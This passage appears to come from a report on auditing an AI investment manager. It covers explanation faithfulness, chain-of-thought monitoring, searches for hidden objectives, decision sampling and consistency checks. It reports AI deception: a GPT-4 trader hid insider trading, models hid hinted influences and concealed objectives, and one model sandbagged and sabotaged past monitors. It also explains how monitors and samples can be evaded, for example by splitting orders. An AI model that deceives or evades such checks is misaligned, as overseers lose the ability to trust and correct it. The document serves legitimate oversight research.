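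The auditor can check the debt figures against official statistics in an hour. Checking the forecast that heavier debt will push the price down takes investment judgment. But the auditor can test whether the debt caused the sale without any investment skill, by running a copy of the manager on the same data with the debt changed back to 60%. If the copy still sells, something missing from the memo was enough to cause the sale.

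Like the memo about the shipping company, this one would leave the fund watching the wrong figures. A faithful memo can be useful even when the manager's reason is wrong. If the manager sold because a data supplier had typed the debt figure as 75% instead of 57%, a memo that cited the debt would lead the auditor to the error.

The reasons AI systems give for investment decisions can contain faulty reasoning or rest on false claims. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) reports that models did many tasks correctly, but that reasoning errors recurred across models, instructions and test periods. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to decide whether to buy a structured note, a packaged investment whose payoff depends on other assets. The agent could have referred the decision to compliance staff, but it went ahead. Its only stated reason was that few allocations remained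 that quarter, a claim the other side had invented to hurry it. The agent cited the claim accurately, so checking its citations would have revealed no error.

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a plausible rationale shows only that a model can write rationales. Such a rationale may still be useful, for example as a hypothesis to test. An auditor could treat the AI manager's memos the same way.

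### Tools that divide a decision among its inputs

Some tools try to explain a model's output without relying on the model's own account. A common one is SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. It starts from the output for typical inputs, swaps in the actual inputs one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each step. Because the result depends on the order of the swaps, SHAP averages over every possible order. If the only inputs are debt and trading volume,

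debt's share = ½ × [f(debt) − f(neither)] + ½ × [f(both) − f(volume)],

where f(debt) is the output when debt has its actual value and volume has its typical one.

Suppose the AI manager sells bonds whenever it forecasts that their price will fall by more than 1%. It forecasts no fall for typical inputs and a 4% fall for the actual ones. It might have added 2 points for high debt and 2 for unusual trading volume, or it might forecast a fall only when the two occur together. SHAP gives debt and volume 2 points each in both cases. But if volume returned to normal while debt stayed high, a manager that adds the two effects would still sell, while one that reacts only to the combination would keep the bonds. An auditor could not tell from the SHAP chart which kind of manager the fund has.

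*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) compares SHAP and a similar tool, LIME, to simple models that learn to predict what a complicated model does near a given input. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has objected to relying on such tools. Her 2019 paper warns that explanations added afterwards may not represent what the model computed, according to CFA Institute's *The Question That Reveals Whether a Quant Manager Can Explain* (2026). A summary that is simpler than the model must differ from it somewhere, and the auditor doesn't know where.

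The CFA Institute article adds that an unfaithful explanation is worse than none because it creates unjustified confidence. It suggests that investors pick a trade and ask the manager to reconstruct it, connecting the signals behind it to economic logic. This is a reasonable test for a human team that runs a model. But if only the AI manager can reconstruct the trade, its reconstruction is another explanation that the auditor has to check for faithfulness.

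SHAP is more useful for finding forbidden inputs. If the mandate bans confidential government data and SHAP attributes a large share of a forecast to such data, the auditor has good reason to investigate. A small share would be weaker evidence of compliance, because the manager could have inferred the same information from other inputs.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text seems likely to be closer to the real decision than a memo the model writes afterwards. A trading experiment shows why an auditor might want more than the memo.

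In 2023 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, gave GPT-4 the role of a trader at a simulated company. The agent received an inside tip about a share and traded on it, although it knew that management disapproved of insider trading. When it reported the trade to its manager, it consistently hid the real reason and gave another one. The researchers designed the situation to tempt the agent, and GPT-4 is now an old model, so the experiment does not measure how often current systems would do this. But it shows that an AI trader can write a false explanation even when no one has asked it to lie.

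A chain of thought can also omit something that influenced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested models on questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

An auditor could adapt this test by running two copies of the AI manager on the bond decision and giving one of them a broker's note that recommends selling. If only that copy sells, and its reasoning never mentions the note, the auditor has found an omission. The auditor would need to run each copy several times, since a language model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes this point about faithfulness tests in general and warns against treating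 one run as definitive.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which written reasoning can be unfaithful and a type of test for each:

| What goes wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer and then writes a justification | Add a cue that changes the answer, and see whether the reasoning mentions it |
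| The model needs to write something in order to think, but the words do not describe its thinking | Alter or remove parts of the reasoning, and see whether performance falls as expected |
| The wording carries information that a reader would not notice | Reword the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning, and see whether performance falls |

No single test covers all of these problems. A manager that passes the hint test might still write reasons that have little to do with how it decides.

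Asking for reasons can also change the decision. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) gave language models risky choices and compared their decisions with those of an idealised rational decision-maker. Most conversational models chose more rationally when they had to add a one-sentence explanation. Asking for a full mathematical explanation often produced less rational choices than asking for a sentence. Auditors should therefore test the AI manager with the same instructions about memos that it receives in live trading, because different instructions may make it invest slightly differently.

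### Testing whether a memo predicts behaviour

Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests become less informative as models improve, because better models make fewer of the mistakes that these tests depend on. They propose judging an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

In their experiment, a model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Another model then predicted how the first would answer a question that differed in one or two details. It made this prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

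(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an observer predicts 80% of the AI manager's decisions without its memos and 86% with them, the score is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. A score of 100% would mean the memos allow perfect prediction, and a negative score would mean they make the observer's predictions less accurate.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 37%. They also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models know something about their own decision-making that an outsider cannot learn from their answers.

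But between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five models making predictions got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It continued straight and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Among the most advanced models, about 7% of explanations were this misleading, and larger commercial models did not do consistently better than smaller ones.

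To use this method on the AI manager, an auditor would create several hundred variations of past decisions, run a copy of the manager on them, and compare its choices with predictions someone made from the memos. But the questions in the experiment had yes-or-no answers and only a few relevant details. Investment decisions draw on far more information, so the scores could be quite different.

An auditor can test the manager's memos by varying its inputs, but the choice of variations matters. If debt and trading volumes usually rise together, a memo that gives debt as the reason for selling would help predict the manager's sales even if volumes caused them. To tell the two causes apart, the auditor would have to include cases in which debt rises and volumes stay normal. An auditor who doesn't know that volumes are important can still vary many other inputs at random while keeping the stated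 reason the same. If the decision often changes, the memo has left something out.

Researchers who study artificial markets have a similar task. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), which uses the written plans of AI traders to study market bubbles, says that researchers must first verify that the plans are not mere "cheap talk". *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the task. This is a reason to repeat such checks for each new system, and it means that faithful explanations of loan decisions would be little evidence of faithful explanations of bond decisions.

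### Reasoning that has become harder to monitor

Even incomplete reasoning can expose misconduct. If the AI manager writes that it will split an order to get around a limit, a monitor that reads the text can raise an alarm before the trade. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring chains of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and final outputs. Such monitoring would mainly give an auditor evidence about the manager's loyalty and honesty, because a monitor that cannot invest well would not notice a sincere but mistaken view of inflation.

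*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from several leading AI companies and other organisations, described monitoring a model's written reasoning as a "new and fragile opportunity". The description looks apt. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can control its written reasoning better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In some tests, it deliberately performed below its ability or carried out sabotage tasks without the monitors detecting it.

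Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, and that it found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning. The results therefore do not show that Astra conceals its reasons in ordinary work, but they make a clean monitoring report less reassuring, because a model that can keep incriminating thoughts out of its text would get the same report whether or not it had behaved well. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that do not depend on the chain of thought.

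Other developers have reported smaller or mixed changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind says that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than the company's past models, although its reasoning remains legible. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was slightly better than an earlier Mythos model at controlling its reasoning. Anthropic's tests still detect unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models. The three companies use different tests, so an auditor cannot rank their models by these results.

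The design of future models may matter more than any of these changes. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a "looped" architecture, which would let it do more of its reasoning internally instead of in words, though Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. The experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies could take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. A public fund that relies on chains of thought to supervise its manager could lose that method with the next version of the model.

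Training can also make written reasoning less honest. If a developer penalises a model for writing about bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out and behave as before. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded chains of thought during some of its training, but after investigating, it concluded that the effect on monitorability was unlikely to be substantial. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says that the company's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would have caused. An auditor should ask the AI manager's developer whether any training rewarded or penalised the text of the manager's reasons.

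The auditor would also need to see the original reasoning, because developers often show customers only a summary or nothing at all. Davies and Bearman recommend giving qualified outsiders access to it, along with relevant details of the model's architecture. They cite a pilot assessment in which AI developers shared raw chains of thought with METR, a non-profit evaluator. A fund could make such access a condition of its contract with the developer. The auditor would not have to invent every test, since *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI has released most of the data behind its monitorability tests.

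### Searching a model for a hidden objective

If the manager's words may be incomplete or false, the auditor can look for evidence elsewhere. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether investigators could find an objective that a model was hiding. Its researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scorers that developers use during training, and not to reveal what it was doing. The scorers supposedly favoured odd habits, such as recommending films or writing numbers with unnecessary decimal places. An AI manager that had learned to please its investment committee instead of serving the fund would have a similar fault.

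Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. Four teams are too few to measure the value of each kind of access, but the result is a strong argument against an audit that consists only of interviews.

A later replication supports that conclusion. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained an openly available model in much the same way. Before the model was trained to conceal its objective, automated questioning got it to reveal the objective. After that training, the model almost never did so, even when the questioner already knew what the objective was.

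The researchers then examined the numbers the model computes internally while it writes, using a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks the numbers down into simpler components called features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. One feature became active when the model exploited the scorers' supposed preferences, whether by adding a film recommendation or an unnecessary decimal place. This suggests that these seemingly unrelated habits have a common cause. But the researchers already knew what they were looking for, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that did not.

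In the bond example, an auditor might find a feature related to trading volumes that is active when the manager decides to sell. They could suppress that feature in a copy of the manager and see if the copy still sells. If the copy kept the bonds, the auditor would have evidence that volumes influenced the decision, whatever reasons the memo gave. They would still not know from this test whether trading on volumes was wise.

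### How often such searches succeed

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured success on a larger scale, using 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours and were trained not to confess. One behaviour was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An auditor might fear something similar from a manager secretly loyal to a company or government. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right.

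The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had another AI model write many varied openings for the target to continue, and did not look inside the target. Tools that read or changed internal representations helped with some models. On the type of model that was easiest to investigate, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools, partly because it wasted time on false leads.

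The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI manager has a hidden objective, and the search never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds nothing, that chance falls to about 11% at the higher success rate and 16% at the lower one. This is useful evidence of loyalty, though far from proof, and much better than the auditor could get from a year of returns.

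Real audits would probably produce false alarms as well. Every model in the experiment had something to find, but an auditor does not know whether the manager has a hidden objective. When one tool changed the models' internal representations to make them more honest, they often reported faults they did not have. Ten guesses per attempt would also give an auditor many accusations to investigate. However, the investigator was a small, cheap model, and a better one might make fewer mistakes.

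It is unclear whether the AI manager would be easier or harder to investigate than these models. The researchers planted each behaviour with a short period of extra training, which may leave clearer traces than an objective that develops gradually. A manager more capable than its auditors might also be better at hiding an objective.

### The cost of decisions that people can check

The fund could try to avoid these problems by letting the manager make only decisions it can explain. Experiments with mathematics problems give some idea of what the fund might give up by doing this.

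Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, first trained a language model to get correct answers to school mathematics problems. It became accurate, but its solutions became so hard to follow that people with 45 seconds to check each one made more mistakes. The researchers then tried a training game in which a large model, the prover, wrote solutions and a much smaller model, the verifier, judged whether they were correct. The prover alternated between a helpful role, rewarded for correct and convincing solutions, and a sneaky role, rewarded for wrong but convincing ones. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on the solutions from earlier rounds.

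Over several rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and people could check them faster and more reliably. But the solutions remained less accurate than those of the model trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts it at 20 percentage points, with about 60% of answers correct instead of 80%.

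Kim and Lee avoided almost all of that loss by training one model to solve the problems and another to translate its solutions into a form that a weak verifier could check. The solver got 57.0% of answers right, and 56.9% were right after translation. A model trained in the original way got only 22.3% right in their experiment, though they say its design may have contributed to the low score. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

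The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases, but nothing required it to keep the solver's reasons. This hardly matters for a mathematics problem, because a valid proof is valid however the answer was found. A bond sale has no such proof, and a translator could replace the manager's reliance on trading volumes with a clear and accurate essay about government debt. The auditor would still not know why the manager sold. Kirchner and colleagues likewise distinguish a legible solution, which lets the reader check whether it is correct, from an explanation of the model's reasoning, which describes how the model reached it.

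Legibility training also requires examples with known answers. A developer could use it to make the AI manager's calculations, data sources and estimates of exposure easier to check, since each has a right answer. But it is often unclear whether a purchase was wise, even after the result is known. Rewarding the manager for convincing the committee of such judgments might only make it more convincing. In the experiment, the sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch as training went on, though the researchers warn that this part of the study may have been flawed.

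Nobody has measured the legibility tax for investing, but the fund can estimate what a restriction would cost under different assumptions. Suppose the AI manager makes 100 equally good, independent bets a year, can explain only half of them, and is allowed to make only those. By Grinold's relation between skill and the number of bets, its information ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.35. If it enlarges the remaining bets to keep the same 4% standard deviation, its active return falls from 2% to about 1.4%, which costs the fund 5.9 billion a year. The auditor would get clearer memos but would wait longer for evidence from returns, because the time until the manager's t-statistic is expected to reach 2 doubles from 16 years to 32.

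The rule could still be worth its cost of 5.9 billion a year. It would break even on average if it reduced the yearly chance of losing 500 billion by about 1.2 percentage points. But it can reduce that chance only if people can recognise a dangerous decision from its explanation. If the committee approves every well-written memo, the rule gives the fund no protection.

It would make more sense for the fund to follow a narrower rule and demand a checkable case only for decisions it could not easily reverse, such as buying a private company. If ten of the 100 bets were of this kind and the manager could explain five of them, forgoing the other five would cost about 0.5 billion a year. The auditor could check the facts and arithmetic in those few cases thoroughly, and could experiment on a copy of the manager to test whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

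## Checking a sample of decisions

An auditor has time to thoroughly check the facts, arithmetic and reasons behind only a fraction of the AI manager's decisions. Carrying out 100 independent bets might take 10,000 separate decisions a year about what to trade, how much and when. Checking a random sample of these decisions, called decision sampling, can still support a conclusion about the rest.

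### What a clean sample shows

If a share p of all decisions is bad, the chance that n random decisions are all good is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate of bad decisions that the auditor cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

An auditor who checks a sample of 300 decisions and finds none bad can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the decisions are bad. That still allows up to 100 bad decisions among 10,000. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes a sample of 3,000 with none bad. If one of the 300 is bad, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

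Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, used this calculation to check an AI model that was screening test questions. They reviewed 150 approved question groups, 50 of each of three kinds, and found no errors. This gave an upper bound on the error rate of 5.82% for each kind and 1.98% for all 150 together.

Sampling is much faster than waiting for returns. A manager that makes 10,000 decisions a year makes 300 in 11 days, so the auditor can check a new sample whenever the developer changes the model.

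### Examiners who make mistakes

The calculation assumes that the examiner recognises every bad decision. If they recognise only 60%, a clean sample of 300 shows that recognisably bad decisions make up less than 1% of the total. The limit on all bad decisions is then 1% / 0.6, or about 1.7%, and it takes 500 clean decisions to bring it back to 1%.

The auditor could estimate the 60% detection rate by secretly giving the examiner some invented decisions with known faults, such as an outdated debt figure. But these would be faults that people can think of, and a superhuman manager may make subtler mistakes. If the examiner notices only 5% of those, finding none in 300 decisions would show only that they affect no more than 20% of the manager's decisions.

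Examiners also raise false alarms. Suppose 1% of decisions are bad, and an examiner flags 60% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 decisions, the examiner would flag 6 of the 10 bad ones and 99 of the 990 good ones, so only about 6% of the alarms would be right. If an alarm counted only when a second examiner with the same error rates but independent errors agreed, about 27% of alarms would be right. However, the pair would catch only 36% of the bad decisions.

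With a 10% false alarm rate, the auditor would practically never see a sample with no alarms. A flawless manager would set off about 30 alarms in 300 decisions, and one with 1% bad decisions would set off 31 or 32, but chance typically moves the count by about 5. To have an 80% chance of telling these managers apart at the usual 5% error rate, the auditor would need to check about 22,600 decisions, more than the manager makes in two years. The auditor would also have to know their false alarm rate exactly.

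Sampling works best for finding faults that an examiner can confirm, such as a wrong figure or a breached limit. When an examiner only disagrees with the judgment of a more capable manager, the examiner will usually be wrong.

### Sampling by money at risk

Even a low rate of bad decisions is dangerous if one of them can ruin the fund. If a single decision among 10,000 is disastrous, a random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including it. A 95% chance would require examining 9,500 decisions.

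Auditors of company accounts deal with this by sampling units of money instead of transactions. Suppose the 10,000 decisions commit 500 billion in total, and the disastrous one commits 10 billion. If the auditor draws one unit of money at random and examines the decision it belongs to, the chance of finding the disaster is 10/500, or 2%. After 300 draws, the chance is 1 − 0.98³⁰⁰, or 99.8%. If the auditor finds no fault in any of the 300 draws, they can be 95% confident that bad decisions account for less than 1% of the money, or 5 billion.

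When choosing which decisions to check, the auditor should weight them by their largest plausible loss. Suppose the AI manager sells crash insurance for 0.1 billion and could lose 50 billion on it. This sale is almost certain to be in the sample if the auditor weights decisions by plausible loss, but has only a 6% chance if they weight them by the money that changes hands. However, weighting by loss works only for losses the auditor can foresee.

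Sampling trades also misses decisions not to trade. If the manager should have sold a failing bank's shares but did nothing, there is no order to examine. The auditor should sample holdings as well, and treat each one as a decision to keep it. Before sampling, they should combine positions that share the same risk, so that many small purchases count as one large one.

### Keeping the choice secret

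If the manager knows which decisions the auditor will examine, it can take special care with them, and the 300 would then be a poor guide to the other 9,700. This could happen even if the manager doesn't intend to deceive, for example if the auditor asks for a fuller memo in advance and the manager analyses those cases more thoroughly.

The auditor can avoid this by choosing the sample only after the manager has made its decisions and recorded its reasons in a log that nobody can edit. Drawing the random numbers in public would let the developer confirm that the auditor had not singled out embarrassing cases. The auditor should also avoid patterns, such as always examining trades on the last day of the month, because the manager could learn them.

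When auditors sample by money, the manager can partly predict which decisions they will check, since the largest are the most likely to be sampled. It might split a 10 billion purchase into 100 orders of 0.1 billion. Each order would have only a 6% chance of being sampled, but there would still be a 99.8% chance of at least one being sampled. Splitting therefore helps the manager only if the auditor examines a sampled order and overlooks the other 99.

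### Asking the same question in different forms

An auditor who samples a decision based on a view of Brazilian growth cannot look up whether that view is right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed a test for such cases in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. The examiner asks a system several related questions whose correct answers are unknown but must be consistent with each other. If the system's answers are inconsistent, at least one is wrong.

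Researchers checked the consistency of Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns doesn't change who should win, provided neither king can castle. Yet doing so changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), in 0.09% of 200,000 such positions. In another test, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then put the chance at 0% once Black had made it. These failures were rare, but a novice could recognise them.

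Language models contradicted themselves far more often. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the probabilities of an event and of its opposite, the two added up to less than 80% or more than 120% in 10.9% of cases. Randomness explained only a small part of the contradictions. When the researchers asked models exactly the same question four times, they found less than a fifth as many serious contradictions as when they reworded it.

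An auditor could apply the same idea to a sampled investment. They would give separate copies of the AI manager the same case, but with the amounts in euros instead of dollars, the evidence in a different order, or the seller's name changed. If the manager buys a property from a customer of the company that developed the AI, but rejects the same property at the same price from a stranger, the auditor has evidence of disloyalty without knowing what the property is worth.

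The copies must not share a memory, or the manager could match its answers without thinking any better. The cases must also be equivalent. For a fund of 1,000 billion, a price forecast may depend on whether the fund buys, so two different forecasts could both be right. Fluri and colleagues warn that their method does not yet handle predictions that affect their own outcomes.

### Probabilities that break the rules of arithmetic

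Suppose the manager gives a 40% chance that a company's profits will rise by at least 1%, and a 50% chance that they will rise by at least 5%. These estimates can't both be right, because any rise of at least 5% is also a rise of at least 1%. The numbers come from an election example by Yuan and colleagues.

Anyone could make money from a manager that traded at these odds. They would buy from it, for 0.40, a contract that pays 1 if profits rise by at least 1%, and sell it, for 0.50, a contract that pays 1 if profits rise by at least 5%.

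| Rise in profits | Received at the start | Payout on contract bought | Payout on contract sold | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1% | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| At least 1% but less than 5% | 0.10 | 1 | 0 | 1.10 |
| At least 5% | 0.10 | 1 | −1 | 0.10 |

The manager loses at least 0.10 whatever happens. Its two errors must add up to at least 10 percentage points, so at least one probability is wrong by 5 points or more, but the auditor cannot tell which. Changing both to 45% would improve both if the true values were 50% and 40%. If they were 40% and 30%, the same change would make a correct forecast wrong.

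*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains how to search for every such contradiction at once. A theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti shows that a set of probabilities allows a guaranteed profit exactly when no single probability distribution could produce all of them. A computer can search for the combination of bets with the largest guaranteed profit, and if no combination guarantees a profit, the answers are consistent.

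Andrews describes similar tests for choices. Suppose one contract pays 1 in a boom and another pays 1 in a recession. When they cost 0.60 and 0.30, the manager buys 40 boom contracts and 20 recession contracts. When the prices are reversed, it buys 20 boom contracts and 40 recession contracts. It pays 30 each time, although the portfolio it chose the other time would have cost 24. If its beliefs and goals stayed the same, no sensible ranking of portfolios explains both choices. In a real market, however, the price change might itself have given the manager a reason to change its beliefs.

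### What consistency reveals about accuracy

These tests would be most useful if consistent forecasters were also accurate. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ran ten kinds of check on a range of forecasters built from language models and compared the results with the forecasters' Brier scores, which measure accuracy.

How closely failures tracked inaccurate forecasts depended heavily on the check. One of the best checks multiplied the forecaster's probability for one event by its probability for a second event if the first happened, then compared the result with its stated probability that both would happen. Failures on this check had a correlation of 0.92 with inaccuracy on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For a check that compared the probabilities of an event and its opposite, the correlations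 were 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on the news questions. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters, and that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

AI forecasters have continued to contradict themselves, though the evidence is mixed. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models already handled mutually exclusive and nested events reliably. But Yuan and colleagues found large contradictions when they separately asked related questions of a forecaster that used GPT-5.1 and web searches. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite typically summed to about 22 percentage points more or less than 100%. Yuan and colleagues trained a smaller model to read the forecaster's reasons and reconcile its answers, which reduced the typical gap to about 7 points and improved the Brier score by 9.3%.

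### A manager that is consistently wrong

A manager can be consistent and still be wrong. If it wrongly predicts that inflation will fall to 2% and stay there, it may buy long-dated bonds however the auditor words the question. Its probabilities for interest rates, bond prices and exchange rates could all be consistent with one another and all be mistaken. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question also passes several of the standard consistency checks, just as it could look calibrated.

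Experiments support this objection. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that corrected its own contradictions on chosen checks. It became more consistent on those checks, but did not reliably become more consistent on others or more accurate. One of Yuan and colleagues' comparison methods removed every contradiction they measured but made the Brier score about 4% worse. Andrews cites a study in which GPT-3.5, now a very old model, averaged more than 0.997 out of 1 on a test of consistent spending, but that score would not justify trusting it with a public fund.

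AI forecasters can also all err in the same direction. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that every model tested predicted scientific advances too late, with median errors from four months to more than two years. A forecaster that predicts every event two years too late can still get their order right.

Inconsistency, however, proves error. If an auditor tests 1,000 separate pairs of questions and finds contradictions in 100, at least 100 of the 2,000 answers are wrong, an error rate of at least 5%. The auditor needs no investment skill to find this minimum. The contradictions don't prove that any of the fund's actual trades was bad, because the AI may have been wrong only about the reworded cases. But if small changes in wording reverse a 10 billion purchase, the fund has good reason to delay it.

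Auditors who test only random cases for contradictions may miss the worst ones. Fluri and colleagues used a search program that repeatedly modified the positions on which the chess engine Leela was least consistent, and found up to nine times as many severe failures as with random positions. Auditors should use both methods, since only random tests give an estimate of how common contradictions are. They could also search cases where rival models disagree with the manager.

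### Splitting a decision into claims

An auditor who cannot judge a whole decision may be able to check most of its parts. Suppose the AI manager pays 8 billion for a port. Its case might consist of these claims:

1. The port will earn 0.5 billion in cash next year under contracts already signed.
2. Its lease has no end date.
3. The purchase is within the mandate's limits.
4. Investors require a return of 8% a year on similar ports.
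5. The port's earnings will grow by 2% a year.
6. The port is therefore worth 0.5 / (0.08 − 0.02) = 8.3 billion.

The auditor can check the contracts, the lease, the limits and the arithmetic, and can compare the 8% with recent sales. Only the growth forecast requires investment judgment that the auditor may lack. The purchase breaks even if growth is 1.75%. If growth is 1%, the port is worth 7.1 billion, and the fund has overpaid by 0.9 billion. The auditor still doesn't know whether the port was a good purchase, but can tell the fund's owners which forecast it depends on. In ten years, they can compare that forecast with the port's actual earnings.

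Decomposition helps less when a decision rests on thousands of weak signals. It can also hide omissions. If a rival plans to build a larger port nearby and the manager doesn't mention it, all six claims might still pass a check of their sources. The auditor therefore has to ask what else would have to be true for the purchase to succeed.

Small errors also accumulate. If a case depends on 20 independent claims, each 99% certain, the chance that all are true is only 82%. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

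### Questioning the manager

The auditor can also question the manager about a decision instead of reading a fixed list of claims. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied a strict form of this called the interactive proof. A powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a claim is true, and the verifier asks questions that the prover cannot predict. In a good protocol, the verifier will probably reject a false claim, however clever the prover is.

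For example, the AI manager might calculate the fund's exposures by multiplying two huge tables of numbers, A and B, to get a third, C. The auditor can check C without repeating the multiplication. They choose a random column r of zeros and ones, multiply B by r and then A by the result, and compare this with C times r. Each step is much quicker than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong, the two columns differ at least half the time, so a wrong table passes five such tests with a probability of at most 1/32, or about 3%.

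Classical theory assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake. Zhang and colleagues extend it to human verifiers, who do. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a properly executed check, and c the lowest chance that the person executes the check properly. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

1 − c(1 − q).

The verifier starts with a score of 1 and divides it by this number after every passed check. The verifier accepts the claim when the score reaches 20 and rejects it if any check fails. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most 1/20, whatever the prover does. The Markov test of returns, which coauthor Dean Foster helped design, uses the same threshold.

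Suppose the manager claims that its portfolio obeys all 100 of the mandate's limits. The auditor checks limits chosen at random, with a 90% chance of doing each check properly and mistakes that are independent. If the portfolio breaches one limit, each check may have as little as a 0.9% chance (0.9 × 0.01) of finding the breach, so the auditor could need 332 checks for a 95% chance of finding it. Checking every limit twice would take only 200 checks and would miss the breach 1% of the time. Random checking saves work mainly when a single error makes a large share of the possible checks fail.

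Longer questioning also gives a true claim more chances to be wrongly rejected. The guaranteed probability of accepting a true claim is the chance that the manager answers adequately times the chance that the auditor checks properly, multiplied across all the checks. At 90% per check, this product is practically zero after 332 checks. To guarantee a 90% chance of accepting a true claim about the 100 limits, the auditor could make no more than about one mistake in 2,800 checks, even if the manager answered perfectly.

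The proof also requires claims that are definitely true or false, and checks with a known chance of exposing a false one. The claim that the portfolio obeys its limits qualifies if the mandate is precise, but the claim that the port was a wise purchase does not. An auditor can still question the manager about the port, but nobody can calculate how often a false answer would go undetected. Zhang and colleagues leave out of the evidence any questions that only clarify an argument, though the answers may help the verifier decide what to check next.

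Nobody has yet tested the method with human verifiers. Zhang and colleagues report experiments in which one language model questioned another without these formal checks. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers to difficult science questions. Answers that Haiku accepted and Sonnet never changed were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the other answers. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it in 6% to 9% of cases.

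Questioning stopped helping on a harder set of questions, Humanity's Last Exam. Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged, but only 25% of its right ones. With a stronger pair, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, right answers still fared better than wrong ones. This suggests that a questioner too far behind the manager in ability may learn nothing from the exchange. One possible response is to have the manager debate an equally capable opponent.

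### Testing whether people understand the decisions

An auditor can also examine the people who are supposed to supervise an AI system. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose this for companies whose AI systems now write most of their code. They found that reviewers in public AI research software projects were writing fewer comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate for code with signs of AI use was 36% of the rate for all code in early 2024. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that reviewers are paying less attention.

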